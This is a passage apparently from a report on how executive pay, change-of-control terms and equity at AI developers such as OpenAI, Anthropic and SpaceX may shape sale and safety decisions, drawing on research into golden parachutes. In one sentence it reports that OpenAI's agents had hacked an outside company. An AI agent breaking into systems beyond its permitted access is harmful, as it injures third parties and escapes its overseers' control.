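Mark Zuckerberg has long taken a salary of $1 at Meta and receives no share awards, so he has none that could vest early in a change of control. Microsoft's proxy statements describe no special change-of-control protection for its executives. Its severance plan pays those dismissed without cause roughly a year's salary and target bonus, with some further vesting.

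Musk's 2025 salary at SpaceX was $54,080, according to The Straits Times, so cash severance set as a multiple of it would be trivial. Gerut counts 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, the one tied to Mars and another that requires data centers in space, both of which also have market-value targets. She estimates that they could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if he met every target. Tesla's 2018 award dropped every target except market value if the company was sold, and for awards of this kind, such a rule would matter far more than any severance.

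Nothing comparable is public for OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. Federal rules will require it to publish a prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing them to investors. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether Sam Altman would receive anything if the company were sold or he were dismissed.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the leaders

Some AI companies have in effect been acquired without a change of control. In these deals, a larger company pays to license the smaller one's technology and hires its founders and best researchers. The smaller company still exists, with the same shareholders but fewer employees.

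In March 2024, Microsoft licensed technology from Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff of about 70. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, of which $620 million was for the license and the rest for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. Investors reportedly got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in.

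Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters. It hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of the 130 or so employees. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid $2.7 billion, which bought out investors at about two and a half times the company's last valuation and brought Shazeer hundreds of millions of dollars. The remaining employees ended up owning most of the company, but the people who built its models had left.

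The split was harsher at Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant. In July 2025, after an agreed sale to OpenAI for about $3 billion had collapsed, Google paid $2.4 billion for a license and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 others. About half of the money reportedly went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired. About 250 employees stayed behind, and those who had joined within the previous year reportedly received nothing. Three days later another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained and promised every employee a share of the proceeds, with early vesting for work already done. The remaining staff got the protections of a conventional acquisition only through this second deal.

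The legal form explains who was left out. Shareholders must vote on a merger or a sale of substantially all the assets, but a nonexclusive license is neither, because the seller keeps the technology. Venture-backed companies' charters often treat an exclusive license of the main technology as a sale, which requires the company to pay its investors in a fixed order. A nonexclusive license usually avoids that clause. Because no change of control has occurred, employees' double triggers do not take effect.

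Antitrust notice was also unnecessary. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act makes buyers of large amounts of voting shares or assets notify US authorities in advance and wait. Anthropic paid $2.5 million in filing fees for each Amodei in October 2026 because of the size of their holdings. Hiring people and taking a nonexclusive license normally requires no filing. Regulators can still investigate afterward. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger under British law, and then cleared it.

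A share purchase can have a similar effect. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The shares carried no votes, so the deal stayed below the usual threshold for a change of control. Scale's employees with vested shares received a payout, unlike Windsurf's newer staff.

The main safeguard in a license-and-hire deal is that the smaller company's board still has to approve the license. A chief executive who negotiates the license while discussing a job with the other company has a conflict of interest, so directors with nothing to gain should decide. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the directors chosen by the Foundation or the trust could refuse the license, but they could not make anyone stay, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Anthropic can make leaving more expensive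 through a new class of employee voting stock, which Rijo says holders lose if they go to work for a rival. A license-and-hire deal has little appeal anyway for a founder with $19.7 billion of Anthropic shares, because most of that fortune would stay invested in the company he and his colleagues had just left.

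## What change-of-control pay did in company takeovers

Contracts show what executives would receive in a sale, but not whether the money changes how they respond to one. Economists have studied that question since the 1980s, mostly by comparing American listed companies that had golden parachutes with those that did not. They look at whether a buyer bids for a company (the "target"), whether the sale goes through, and how large the premium is, meaning the percentage by which the buyer's price exceeds the share price before the announcement.

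### The first results

An early study by Richard Lambert and David Larcker (1985) found that share prices tended to rise when companies announced new parachutes between 1975 and 1982, according to Fich, Cai and Tran (2010), in *Stock Option Grants to Target CEOs during Private Merger Negotiations*. Investors may have expected executives with parachutes to put up less resistance to a profitable sale. But executives have the most reason to ask for a parachute when they know a buyer is interested, so investors may have taken the news as a hint that a bid was coming. In that case the parachute would predict the sale without causing it, an ambiguity that every later study has had to deal with.

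For some years the findings conflicted. Machlin, Choe and Miles (1993) found that parachutes made a takeover more likely to succeed, and that larger parachutes were associated with higher premiums. *How Managerial Wealth Affects the Tender Offer Process* (Cotter and Zenner, 1994) found that in tender offers, where a buyer offers to buy shares directly from their holders, managers who stood to gain more wealth resisted less and the offers succeeded more often. This was true of gains on the managers' own shares, but not of gains from their parachutes. Lefanowicz, Robinson and Smith (2000) found no link between parachute payments and shareholders' gains in 306 acquisitions from 1980 to 1995.

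### Likelier sales at lower prices

The confusion may arise partly because a parachute's dollar value is a poor measure of how strongly it encourages a chief executive to accept a sale. A payment of $5 million matters much more to a chief executive who is about to retire than to one who expects ten more years of high pay. *On the Importance of Golden Parachutes* (Fich, Tran and Walkling, 2013) therefore compares each parachute with the future pay that the chief executive would lose in a sale. It estimates this loss from current pay, assuming that chief executives retire at 65 and may leave earlier for other reasons. The estimated loss averaged almost $40 million across 851 bids from 1999 to 2007.

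The average parachute was $4.87 million and the median $2.55 million. Parachutes replaced only about an eighth of the pay that chief executives lost. Most of what they received came from their shares and options. Including those gains, the average package was worth almost $36 million.

Parachutes that replaced more of the lost pay went with likelier sales and lower prices. When this ratio rose by one standard deviation, a bid was 6.9 percentage points more likely to end in a sale, and the premium was 2.6 points lower. That is about $127 million on the average deal. The two effects almost cancel out for shareholders of a company that already has a bid:

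- With an average parachute, the chance of completion is 87.8% and the premium 35.9%, so the expected premium is 0.878 × 35.9%, or 31.5%.
- With the larger parachute, the figures are 94.7% and 33.3%, and the expected premium is again 31.5%.

The calculation assumes that shareholders get nothing extra if the bid fails, but a better bid may follow or the company may do well alone. The buyer's shareholders seem to have gained as well. One standard deviation more change-of-control pay was associated with an extra 0.7% on the buyer's share price around the announcement, worth about $205 million to the average buyer. Fich and his co-authors interpret this as a transfer from the target's shareholders, but add that some of those sales might not have happened otherwise.

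A study that covers only companies that received bids cannot show whether parachutes attract bids. *Golden Parachutes and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2014) started from all the companies covered between 1990 and 2006 by the Investor Responsibility Research Center, which tracked governance rules. Each of the center's eight surveys covered 1,400 to 2,000 companies, and the share with parachutes rose from 50% to 78% over the period. After allowing for size, debt, industry and other takeover defenses, companies with a parachute were roughly 30% more likely to receive a bid in the following year and about a third more likely to be sold. When companies with a parachute were sold, the premium was around four percentage points lower.

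To combine these effects, Bebchuk and his co-authors counted the premium as zero in every year in which a company was not sold. They found that parachutes raised the expected premium by 0.36 percentage points a year, or $36 million a year for a company worth $10 billion. Fich and his co-authors ran a similar test and also found a gain. Takeover premiums alone would give shareholders a modest reason to favor parachutes.

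### What happened to the share price

Bebchuk and his co-authors also tracked share returns before, during and after the adoption of a parachute. They compared companies that adopted one with companies that did not, adjusting for market risk, company size, valuation and recent price trends. The table gives the adopters' yearly shortfall in returns. Value-weighted figures give larger companies more weight, while equal-weighted figures treat all companies alike.

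| Period | Value-weighted | Equal-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | −6.9% | −4.1% |
| Around adoption | −4.4% | −2.4% |
| After adoption, leaving out companies that were sold | −4.4% | −3.3% |
| After adoption, including companies that were sold | −3.8% | −2.8% |

The last row matters most because it includes the premiums shareholders received. For the $10 billion company, a shortfall of 3.8% is $380 million a year, more than ten times the gain in expected premiums. Bebchuk and his co-authors suggest two reasons why a parachute might cause such a large shortfall. Executives who no longer fear a takeover may run the company less carefully. They may also sell when they privately know the company is worth more on its own.

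Both effects are plausible, but the size of the shortfall is a reason for doubt. The median parachute in Fich's sample cost $2.55 million, and it is hard to see how a parachute of that size could cost shareholders hundreds of millions of dollars every year. The shortfall was also largest before the companies had parachutes. Much of it probably reflects companies already in decline, whose executives sought protection because they expected a takeover. Bebchuk and his co-authors accept that such selection explains part of the pattern and present harm from parachutes as a possibility.

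### Separating cause from expectation

Bebchuk and his co-authors used the age of golden parachutes to test whether they cause company sales or merely precede them. If executives adopt parachutes because they have heard of a coming bid, the link with takeovers should be strong for new parachutes and fade within a few years. They compared parachutes less than two or three years old with older ones. Both were associated with more acquisitions, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance.

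This is good evidence against short-lived inside knowledge as the explanation, but weaker evidence against lasting differences between companies. For example, a mid-sized company in a consolidating industry may be an obvious takeover target for a decade, and its executives may insist on protection throughout.

Fich and his co-authors worried about a different error, that companies expecting a poor price might promise larger parachutes. To test for it, they needed a factor that affected the parachute but had no effect of its own on the price, and they chose whether the chief executive was the company's founder. The share of lost pay that parachutes replaced was 14.3 percentage points lower for founders than for other chief executives, and founder status showed no separate link with the premium. Using founder status to help predict the size of the parachute, they estimated that replacing another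 10 points of lost pay lowered the premium by about 3 points. They found no effect of the premium on the size of the parachute.

The method fails if founders influence the price in some way that the data do not capture. For example, a founder who loves being in charge may hold out for a higher price whatever her contract provides, and that would also make small parachutes go with high premiums. The paper also corrected for the chance that a company has a parachute and the chance that it becomes a target, and it added measures of bargaining power. Larger parachutes still went with lower premiums after all of these checks. The paper acknowledges that the corrections depend on how well its models predict parachutes and bids.

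There is fairly strong evidence that golden parachutes make a company more likely to be sold, and only a little weaker evidence that they lower the sale price. Whether they reduce the company's long-run value is much less certain.

### Terms negotiated during the sale

An executive whose contract already includes a golden parachute does not have to give the buyer anything to get it. She may have to if she negotiates new money or a new job while negotiating the sale price. In *What's In It For Me?* (2002, published 2004), Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack studied 311 completed sales of listed American companies announced from 1995 to 1997. Fewer than 3% began with an unsolicited bid, so the chief executives had room to bargain.

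In 12% of the sales with available data, the target's board increased the chief executive's golden parachute when it approved the merger, by $3.25 million on average. In 27%, the chief executive received a special cash payment averaging $4.4 million, usually described as a consulting fee or as payment for not competing with the buyer. Chief executives who became officers of the buying company received about $4.7 million less in these extra payments than those who did not. Buyers seem to have paid some chief executives to give up power, while others in effect accepted less cash in exchange for a job with the buyer.

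Hartzell and his co-authors examined whether shareholders received a lower premium when the target's chief executive got any of seven kinds of special treatment: an increased parachute, a special payment, a seat on the buyer's board or one of four levels of executive job. All seven were associated with a lower premium. None of the differences was statistically significant on its own, but together they were significant at the 8% level, short of the usual 5% standard. Among chief executives who held less than $12.15 million of the target's shares and options, the combined effect was about 50% larger and met the 5% standard. One would expect this, because a chief executive with few shares loses little when the price falls. The sample contains only completed sales, so it leaves out any chief executive who turned down a good offer because the personal terms were poor.

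Wulf (2004), in *Do CEOs in Mergers Trade Power for Premium?*, studied mergers of equals, friendly mergers that give the two companies roughly equal representation on the new board. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *CEOs Serve Themselves First in Mergers of Equals*, she analyzed 40 of them. The target's shareholders did worse when more of its directors joined the new board and when the agreement set out who would later become chief executive or chairman. But Bargeron, Schlingemann, Stulz and Zutter (2009) found that premiums in cash purchases from 1994 to 2006 were no lower when the buyer kept the target's chief executive. The findings may be compatible, since a merger of equals leaves far more power to divide than a cash purchase does.

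Some boards granted executives stock options during secret merger talks. In February 2008, while the technology company Electronic Data Systems was negotiating its sale to Hewlett-Packard, its board gave chief executive Ronald Rittenmeyer options on 2 million shares, more than ten times as many as in any of his regular grants. Hewlett-Packard announced the purchase in May at $25 a share. The options had an exercise price of $18.30, so Rittenmeyer stood to make $13.4 million.

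Fich and colleagues studied 920 bids from 1999 to 2007 and found similar grants at 123 companies, or about 13%, counting any made outside a company's usual yearly schedule. The grants were more common where the chief executive had a small parachute or would lose a lot of future pay. Each dollar less of parachute went with about $1.03 to $1.11 more in options, so boards seem to have used the grants to make up for small parachutes. Sales with these grants were 12 percentage points more likely to go through, and their premiums were 4.4 percentage points lower. On the average deal, shareholders received $215 million less, or about $62 for every dollar of the $3.46 million the chief executive made from the options.

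A chief executive who accepts a lower sale price in exchange for options also loses money on her own shares. At these averages, a chief executive who owned 1.6% of the company would lose as much from the lower price as she gained from the options. The median chief executive in the parachute study, which covers the same years, owned 1.8%. The trade therefore benefits only leaders with small stakes, or those who value a certain sale above a higher price. Other differences between the companies may also explain part of the $215 million.

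One such difference could be quality, since companies that grant late options might be poor businesses that buyers would not want at full price. To test this, Fich and his co-authors looked at buyers' share prices around the announcement. Buyers' returns were about two percentage points higher when the target had granted late options, after adjusting for other features of the deals, so the buyers appear to have got a bargain. The targets had also been more profitable than their industries in the year before.

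*Contractual revisions in compensation* (Fich, Rice and Tran, 2016), a later paper on cash bonuses, supports a kinder interpretation. In EXEL Magazine's *Seeing Green*, Fich explains that buyers paid less when the target's chief executive received a merger bonus, but they also gained less because the two companies had little to offer each other. In such cases, a bonus may make possible a modest but worthwhile merger that the chief executive's old contract gave her no reason to accept. Boards judging a payment added late in a deal can also compare the price with the buyer's expected gain, since a low price is more suspicious when that gain is large.

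### Chief executives near retirement

Chief executives who are about to retire lose little if a takeover ends their jobs, so researchers can also study personal motives by comparing executives of different ages, without looking at contracts. *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2015) compared companies whose chief executives were close to 65 with companies whose leaders were younger. An earlier draft, summarized by the National Bureau of Economic Research under the same title, covered 5,537 listed American companies from 1992 to 2008. In that draft, the chance of receiving a bid was close to 4% a year for companies with younger chief executives and about 6% for those with chief executives at retirement age.

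A coming bid doesn't affect when a chief executive turns 65, so this comparison avoids the main problem with parachutes. One weakness is that a board that needs a new chief executive anyway may see a sale as a convenient way to find one. But Jenter and Lewellen found that the effect of age was much weaker at better-governed companies, judged by measures such as board size and the shares held by directors and large investors. If sales near retirement were mainly a sensible answer to succession, good governance should not make them rarer. The finding suggests that leaders' preferences matter most where boards are weak.

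Fich, Tran and Walkling cite the 2011 draft as finding that premiums were eight to ten points lower when the target's chief executive was of retirement age, but in the published paper, premiums are similar for older and younger chief executives. The published result implies that some younger chief executives had been blocking sales at good prices, and that shareholders lost those premiums without seeing a bid.

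### What carries over to frontier AI developers

Every sample described here ends by 2008, before shareholders had an advisory vote on parachutes and before AI companies began making deals in which the buyer licenses their technology and hires their leaders. Frontier AI developers also differ from the sampled companies in who controls them, what they are worth and who could buy them.

**Founder control.** Bebchuk and his co-authors left out companies with more than one class of voting shares, such as Meta and SpaceX, so their results come from companies where the chief executive usually could not outvote all the other shareholders. If a buyer cut its premium by 4.4 percentage points, Dario Amodei would lose about $870 million on his Anthropic shares at the offering price. No payment of the size in these studies would persuade him to accept that loss.

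Hired executives are more like the people in the data. The same price cut would cost Krishna Rao about $35 million, far less than the roughly $405 million of unvested options that his contract protects. If he did not already have that protection, he would have a strong reason to accept a lower price in exchange for it. This is an argument for settling such terms long before a bid.

Unusually for a chief executive, Sam Altman owned no shares of his own in OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025. If that is still true, he would lose nothing directly from a lower sale price, and the findings on chief executives with small stakes would apply to him especially strongly. A buyer could offer him a powerful job or a large grant of its own shares. Directors negotiating a sale of OpenAI would need to know about any such offer before they discussed the price.

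The average deal in Fich's parachute study was worth $4.76 billion, about a hundredth of OpenAI's valuation in October 2025. Few buyers could afford a frontier developer, so a chief executive who turns one away cannot count on another. Waiting can still be worthwhile. Anthropic's shares rose from $17.66 at the end of 2025 to $83 in the November 2026 offering, while a buyer who had paid the average premium of 35.9% at the end of 2025 would have got them for $24. The timing of a sale can matter far more than a few points of premium, so a parachute that makes a leader willing to sell early could be very expensive for shareholders.

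The companies rich enough to buy a frontier developer are often its investors and its suppliers of computing power. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, has long supplied it with cloud computing. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Such a buyer can offer cheaper chips if the leaders agree to a takeover and worse terms if they refuse, without putting anything in an executive's contract. The studies capture little of this. Fich, Tran and Walkling allowed for trade between the buyer's industry and the target's, but not for the target's dependence on the buyer. Hartzell and his co-authors dropped eight deals because the buyer already held a dominant stake.

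A low premium is also harder to interpret when the target is a PBC. Economists treat it as a sign that the chief executive may have failed to get shareholders a fair price. But a PBC can choose a safer buyer over a higher bidder, so a self-interested chief executive can cite safety to justify a poor price. Directors can test that justification by asking what she would personally receive from each bidder.

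None of these studies includes a safety halt, or a transfer of control to a nonprofit or government that pays shareholders no premium, so they cannot show whether severance makes a leader more willing to accept one. Jenter and Lewellen's result probably applies best to these cases, because it concerns what leaders lose when they give up their jobs, whoever takes over. By that measure, AI leaders have a lot to lose because they are far from retirement. Altman is 41, Zuckerberg 42 and Amodei 43. But their outside prospects are better than those of the executives in the 1990s data. Of the chief executives whose careers the Hartzell study traced, 58% retired, moved to nonprofit or government work, or disappeared from the records. A departing AI leader could raise money for a new company within weeks, but could not easily replace their influence over the models that the old company has already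 built.

A leader may therefore agree to a sale only if the buyer promises her a continuing say over safety. The record of such promises is poor. Half of the chief executives in the 1990s sample began as officers of the merged company, but only about a third were still there when it issued its first proxy statement. Of those who became its chief executive, president or chairman, more than two-thirds had left within three years. Seven deals included an agreement on when the top job would change hands, and only one handover went as planned. A leader who wants a lasting say over safety would do better to have it written into the merged company's charter, which a new chief executive cannot change alone.

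## How pay in office affects decisions about safety

Chief executives rarely face a sale of the company or their own dismissal. They decide far more often whether to delay a release by a month, how much computing power to give the safety team, or whether to show the board a worrying test result. Their shares and bonuses may influence those decisions, while severance has little bearing on them.

### Why share-based pay rewards growth and risk

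An executive who owns shares gains from anything that raises the company's value, and at a frontier AI developer that often means releasing a better model sooner. She also bears part of the company's losses, which gives her a reason to avoid lawsuits and scandals. But the most she can lose is the value of her shares, however much harm the company does to other people.

Suppose a developer worth $900 billion can release a model that would add $15 billion to its value, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $3 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. On average, shareholders would gain almost $15 billion and lose $9 billion, so the release would leave them about $6 billion better off. A leader with 2% of the shares would be about $120 million better off on average. Even if the victims of an accident received the whole company, they would be $2.1 trillion short, which at a 1% chance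 is an average loss of $21 billion.

Stock options encourage risk more strongly than shares do, because their holder gains when the price rises and loses nothing more once it falls below the exercise price. Suppose an executive has options to buy $30 million of shares at today's price. A careful release would raise the share price by 5% for certain, while a rushed one would be equally likely to raise it by 40% or cut it by 40%. Shareholders would do better with the careful release, since the rushed one would gain them nothing on average. The executive would make $1.5 million from the careful release but an average of $6 million from the rushed one. She would have to own more than $90 million of shares outright before the careful release paid her more.

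Options may encourage executives to take risks, but an executive with most of her wealth in one company may still avoid risk, so theory alone cannot establish whether options make leaders bolder. Boards often set option grants for several years at a time, so a grant can jump in the year a new plan begins, whatever the company is doing then. Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend used these jumps to test the effect of options in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017). They found that a 10% larger grant of new options made the share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile, mostly because companies borrowed more. The design is strong, but the findings may not apply to safety decisions at AI developers, because heavy debt is a different danger from a badly tested AI model and founders' wealth is mostly in shares.

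### When only one part of the job can be measured

A board can count revenue and users every quarter. It cannot observe how far an extra month of testing reduced the chance of a disaster. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when one task has a usable measure and another has none. For a manager who does not mind risk, their result comes down to

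b = G − d·S

where b is the best bonus for each unit of growth work, G is what that unit is worth to the employer, S is what a unit of safety work is worth, and d is the amount of safety work the manager drops for each extra unit of growth work.

If a unit of growth work is worth $1 and displaces half a unit of safety work worth $1.50 a unit, the best bonus is 25 cents per unit of growth work. If safety work is worth $2 a unit or more, the employer should pay no growth bonus. Any bonus should be smaller if the manager dislikes risk and the measure of growth is unreliable. In the model, the manager does some safety work without extra pay, out of conscience or professional pride. A strong growth bonus draws her attention away from that work even if her values do not change.

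A pay committee can easily weaken a hired manager's financial incentive to pursue growth, but it has almost no way to weaken a founder's. A founder who owns 2% of the company gains 2 cents from every dollar added to the company's value, whatever the committee decides.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the measurable work under strong incentives and another does the hard-to-measure work for steady pay. An AI developer could pay its safety staff flat salaries and give them their own authority over releases. In practice, AI developers pay technical staff heavily in shares. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). A safety researcher paid this way loses money when a release is delayed, just as a product manager does.

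The timing of pay matters too. In the laboratory experiment that supported part of Manso's theory, Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso (2013) had subjects run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Each subject began with a letter from the previous manager describing a recipe and location that made a modest profit. A better location existed, but finding the right recipe and price for it meant losing money at first. One group received a fixed wage, a second received half the profits of every round, and a third received half the profits of the last ten rounds only. By the end, about 80% of the third group had moved to the better location, compared with about 60% of those on the fixed wage and 40% of those paid for every round. Pay based on each quarter's results seems to discourage choices that cost money now and help later. The subjects were risking only their own earnings, though, so the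 experiment does not show how pay affects people whose choices endanger others.

### What the leaders receive

Annual pay is a poor guide to the incentives of AI leaders. The Straits Times reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for his security. His pay was $213.9 million by a second official measure, which includes changes in the value of his unvested shares.

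| Leader | Latest reported annual pay | Wealth that depends on the AI business | Known conditions on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | $54,080 (2025) | About 42% of the equity in April 2026, including shares not yet vested | Market value, a Mars colony, data centers in space |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | $76,001 (2024) | No direct equity, but over $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI | Not public |
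| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Not public | OpenAI stake of almost $30 billion | Not public |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $17.96 million (2025) | Shares and options worth about $19.7 billion | Staying at the company, the stock listing |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | $90.6 million (fiscal 2026) | Microsoft shares | Mostly revenue growth, profit and shareholder return, with a small part for security |

### Musk's award for Mars

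In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk 1 billion restricted Class B shares. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the shares vest in 15 equal steps as the company's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but none vest until SpaceX has established a permanent colony of at least one million people on Mars. *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (Ervine, 2026) notes that the award has no time limit. Musk only has to still be employed when the board certifies the result.

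A second award covers about 302 million shares and replaced one that Musk had received from xAI. It requires a market value of up to $6.565 trillion and data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. A hundred terawatts is nearly 30 times the average output of all the world's power plants. The award therefore rewards expanding AI computing, and none of its conditions concern what the AI does. A binding halt on training would make both targets harder to reach.

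The awards may still have little direct effect on Musk's decisions because their targets are so remote. His existing shares gain or lose value every trading day and probably matter more to him. But he would forfeit the awards if he left, so a payoff that Gerut put at up to $700 billion gives him a reason to refuse any governance change that ends his employment. He can also vote all the restricted shares now. He gave up 25 million ordinary one-vote shares that he had already earned to get the second award, which gave him about 3 billion votes.

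Musk also influences other executives' pay. He has had the main responsibility for setting it, and SpaceX says its new compensation committee will consult him about everyone's pay except his own. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, received $85.8 million in 2025, nearly all of it in options. An executive in her position who argued for a costly delay would be arguing against her own financial interest and against the person who helps set her next grant.

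### Altman's outside investments and Brockman's stake

Altman has almost nothing to lose directly if OpenAI's value falls, but his other investments do depend on its business. A document shown in court in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, gave the value at the end of 2025 of his holdings in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) lists $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on aging. His stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was worth only $3.2 million.

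Altman's stake in Helion matters most. He owns nearly a third of the company, which has no revenue and which private investors have valued at $5.4 billion. Its prospects depend on customers who will need enormous amounts of electricity, and AI developers are the obvious ones. Altman testified that he suggested a partnership with Helion to OpenAI's board in late 2022 and vouched for the deal, according to Reuters. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an agreement in 2024, and he left Helion's board in March 2026 as they explored a larger agreement. GeekWire reports that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, including while he chaired Helion's board.

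A leader who owns shares in a supplier but none in the buyer has an unusual conflict of interest. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, a holder of 31% of Helion would gain up to $31 million and, with no OpenAI shares, would bear none of the loss. Recusal is the normal remedy for conflicts over particular contracts, but it cannot cover a decision about how fast OpenAI should grow, which affects the value of every energy and chip supplier at once. If a safety halt cut Helion's value by 10%, Altman would lose about $170 million.

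Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, would lose almost US$3 billion if OpenAI's value fell by 10%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) puts his stake at almost US$30 billion. Brockman also told the court that he owns shares in Cerebras and Helion and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Musk's adviser Jared Birchall had predicted in an email that the fund interest would give Brockman "greater allegiance to Sam." Musk's lawyers clearly stood to benefit from that argument, and Brockman did not accept that he was loyal to Altman in that way. But the arrangement weakens Brockman as a check on Altman, because part of Brockman's wealth depends on how well Altman's investments do.

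### Is a leader without equity freer to accept limits?

A leader with no shares has s = 0 in the inequality for accepting a governance change, so the term for lost wealth disappears. She accepts a halt if the good she thinks it does outweighs the power she gives up. On money alone, Altman should therefore find a halt easier to accept than Brockman or Amodei would.

*Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports an October interview with Vanity Fair in which Altman said that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of returns if the two ever conflicted. Asked what would happen if the share price fell because OpenAI missed its profit targets, he answered, "Then it falls." He also said that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. An executive gives up little by making such promises before a listing, and even less if he owns no shares.

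In the same interview, Altman called his decision to take no equity a mistake and said it had become a "big trust-destroying thing." Investors and colleagues can see at least part of what a leader with shares wants, but they have to guess at the motives of a leader without any. Altman repeated the regret at the New York Times DealBook Summit, where Brockman said he had urged Altman to take shares. "I should have listened to Greg," Altman said, according to NDTV Profit. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true" and called it the most interesting and most impactful job in the world. These benefits of the job make B large in the inequality. Having no equity removes his financial reason to resist a halt, but he would still lose power in a halt, as he would in a sale or dismissal.

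A leader without shares today may also expect some later. OpenAI considered giving Altman equity in 2024. A chief executive who regrets having no equity has a reason to stay on good terms with the investors and directors who could approve a grant. He also needs the support of people around him who own shares.

OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of how pay affects decisions about safety. The company filed confidentially for a stock offering in June. Altman later told Fortune that, with everything happening in safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, according to The Indian Express (2026). He added that companies should not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way of reducing the risk from AI. The delay did not affect any shares of his own, but employees had to wait longer for a public market in theirs. Anthropic, whose founders each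 hold about $20 billion of its stock, went ahead with its offering in November, although Amodei had published an essay in September urging developers to improve their most advanced models more slowly.

That contrast fits the idea that equity matters, but it is only one pair of companies. OpenAI also had other reasons to postpone its stock offering, which might have persuaded an owner with billions at stake to do the same. Its agents had recently hacked an outside company, which would have made the offering harder to sell. It had also raised $110 billion in March at a valuation of $840 billion, so it could wait without running short of cash.

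### Anthropic's listing condition and the 80% pledge

According to Financial Express, the listing condition on the Amodeis' pay applied to the 1,717,000 RSUs that each received in June 2025 and another 537,430 in July 2026, which could vest only once the registration statement for the offering took effect. At the $83 offer price, the two awards are worth about $187 million to each of them. Private companies often use this condition so that employees don't owe tax on shares they can't yet sell. But it also rewards going public, a decision that OpenAI's chief executive had postponed on safety grounds. Less than 1% of the founders' wealth of nearly $20 billion each depended on the condition, but it could matter a great deal to an employee whose savings were mostly unvested stock.

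In February 2026 each Amodei also received RSUs and options worth about $290 million at the offer price. Rao, the chief financial officer, received awards worth about $228 million at that price. The reported conditions for all these awards are time at the company and the listing, and neither concerns safety.

The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity could weaken their interest in the share price, but it is not legally binding, and they still own the shares when they decide whether to release a model. Charitable funds hold 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei votes, while 80% of his own holding would be about 190 million shares. He may have given away other shares without keeping the votes.

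The pledge also does not change the incentives of a founder who values the charity's money as much as his own. He could feel less embarrassed about pursuing growth, since the money is for others. Amodei's stated concern is the concentration of wealth, which is a reason to give money away whether or not doing so affects his judgment about safety. A stronger pledge would transfer the shares irrevocably to an independent foundation that sold them steadily. In 2024, Altman made a looser promise than Amodei's by signing the Giving Pledge, which commits signatories morally, but not legally, to give away at least half of their wealth.

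### Equity and the silence of former staff

Share-based pay can also affect safety decisions by discouraging people from revealing problems. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, which workers normally regard as theirs.

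Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign because he wanted to be free to criticize the company. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing this and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that granted similar powers, some with Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promise not to criticize it.

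OpenAI could also punish a critic without cancelling their equity. Its shares had no public market, so employees could sell only when the company arranged a sale, and the documents let it decide who took part. Equity would have no practical value to someone barred from every sale. This pressure is harder to apply at a listed company, where staff can sell on the stock exchange once any initial restriction ends.

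The episode matters for safety because former researchers are among the few people who know what a company's tests found and are in a position to discuss it. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, bars large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or inside the company, but it does not protect public criticism in general.

### Microsoft's bonus for security

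Microsoft has gone further than the other developers in the table by paying its executives partly for security, a goal that resembles safety. After Chinese and Russian hackers broke into Microsoft's email systems, Nadella asked the board to cut his 2024 bonus. Fortune (2024) reports that he received $5.2 million instead of the $10.66 million the company's results would have earned him. The next year, Microsoft made security a formal measure in executive pay for the first time, according to GeekWire (2025).

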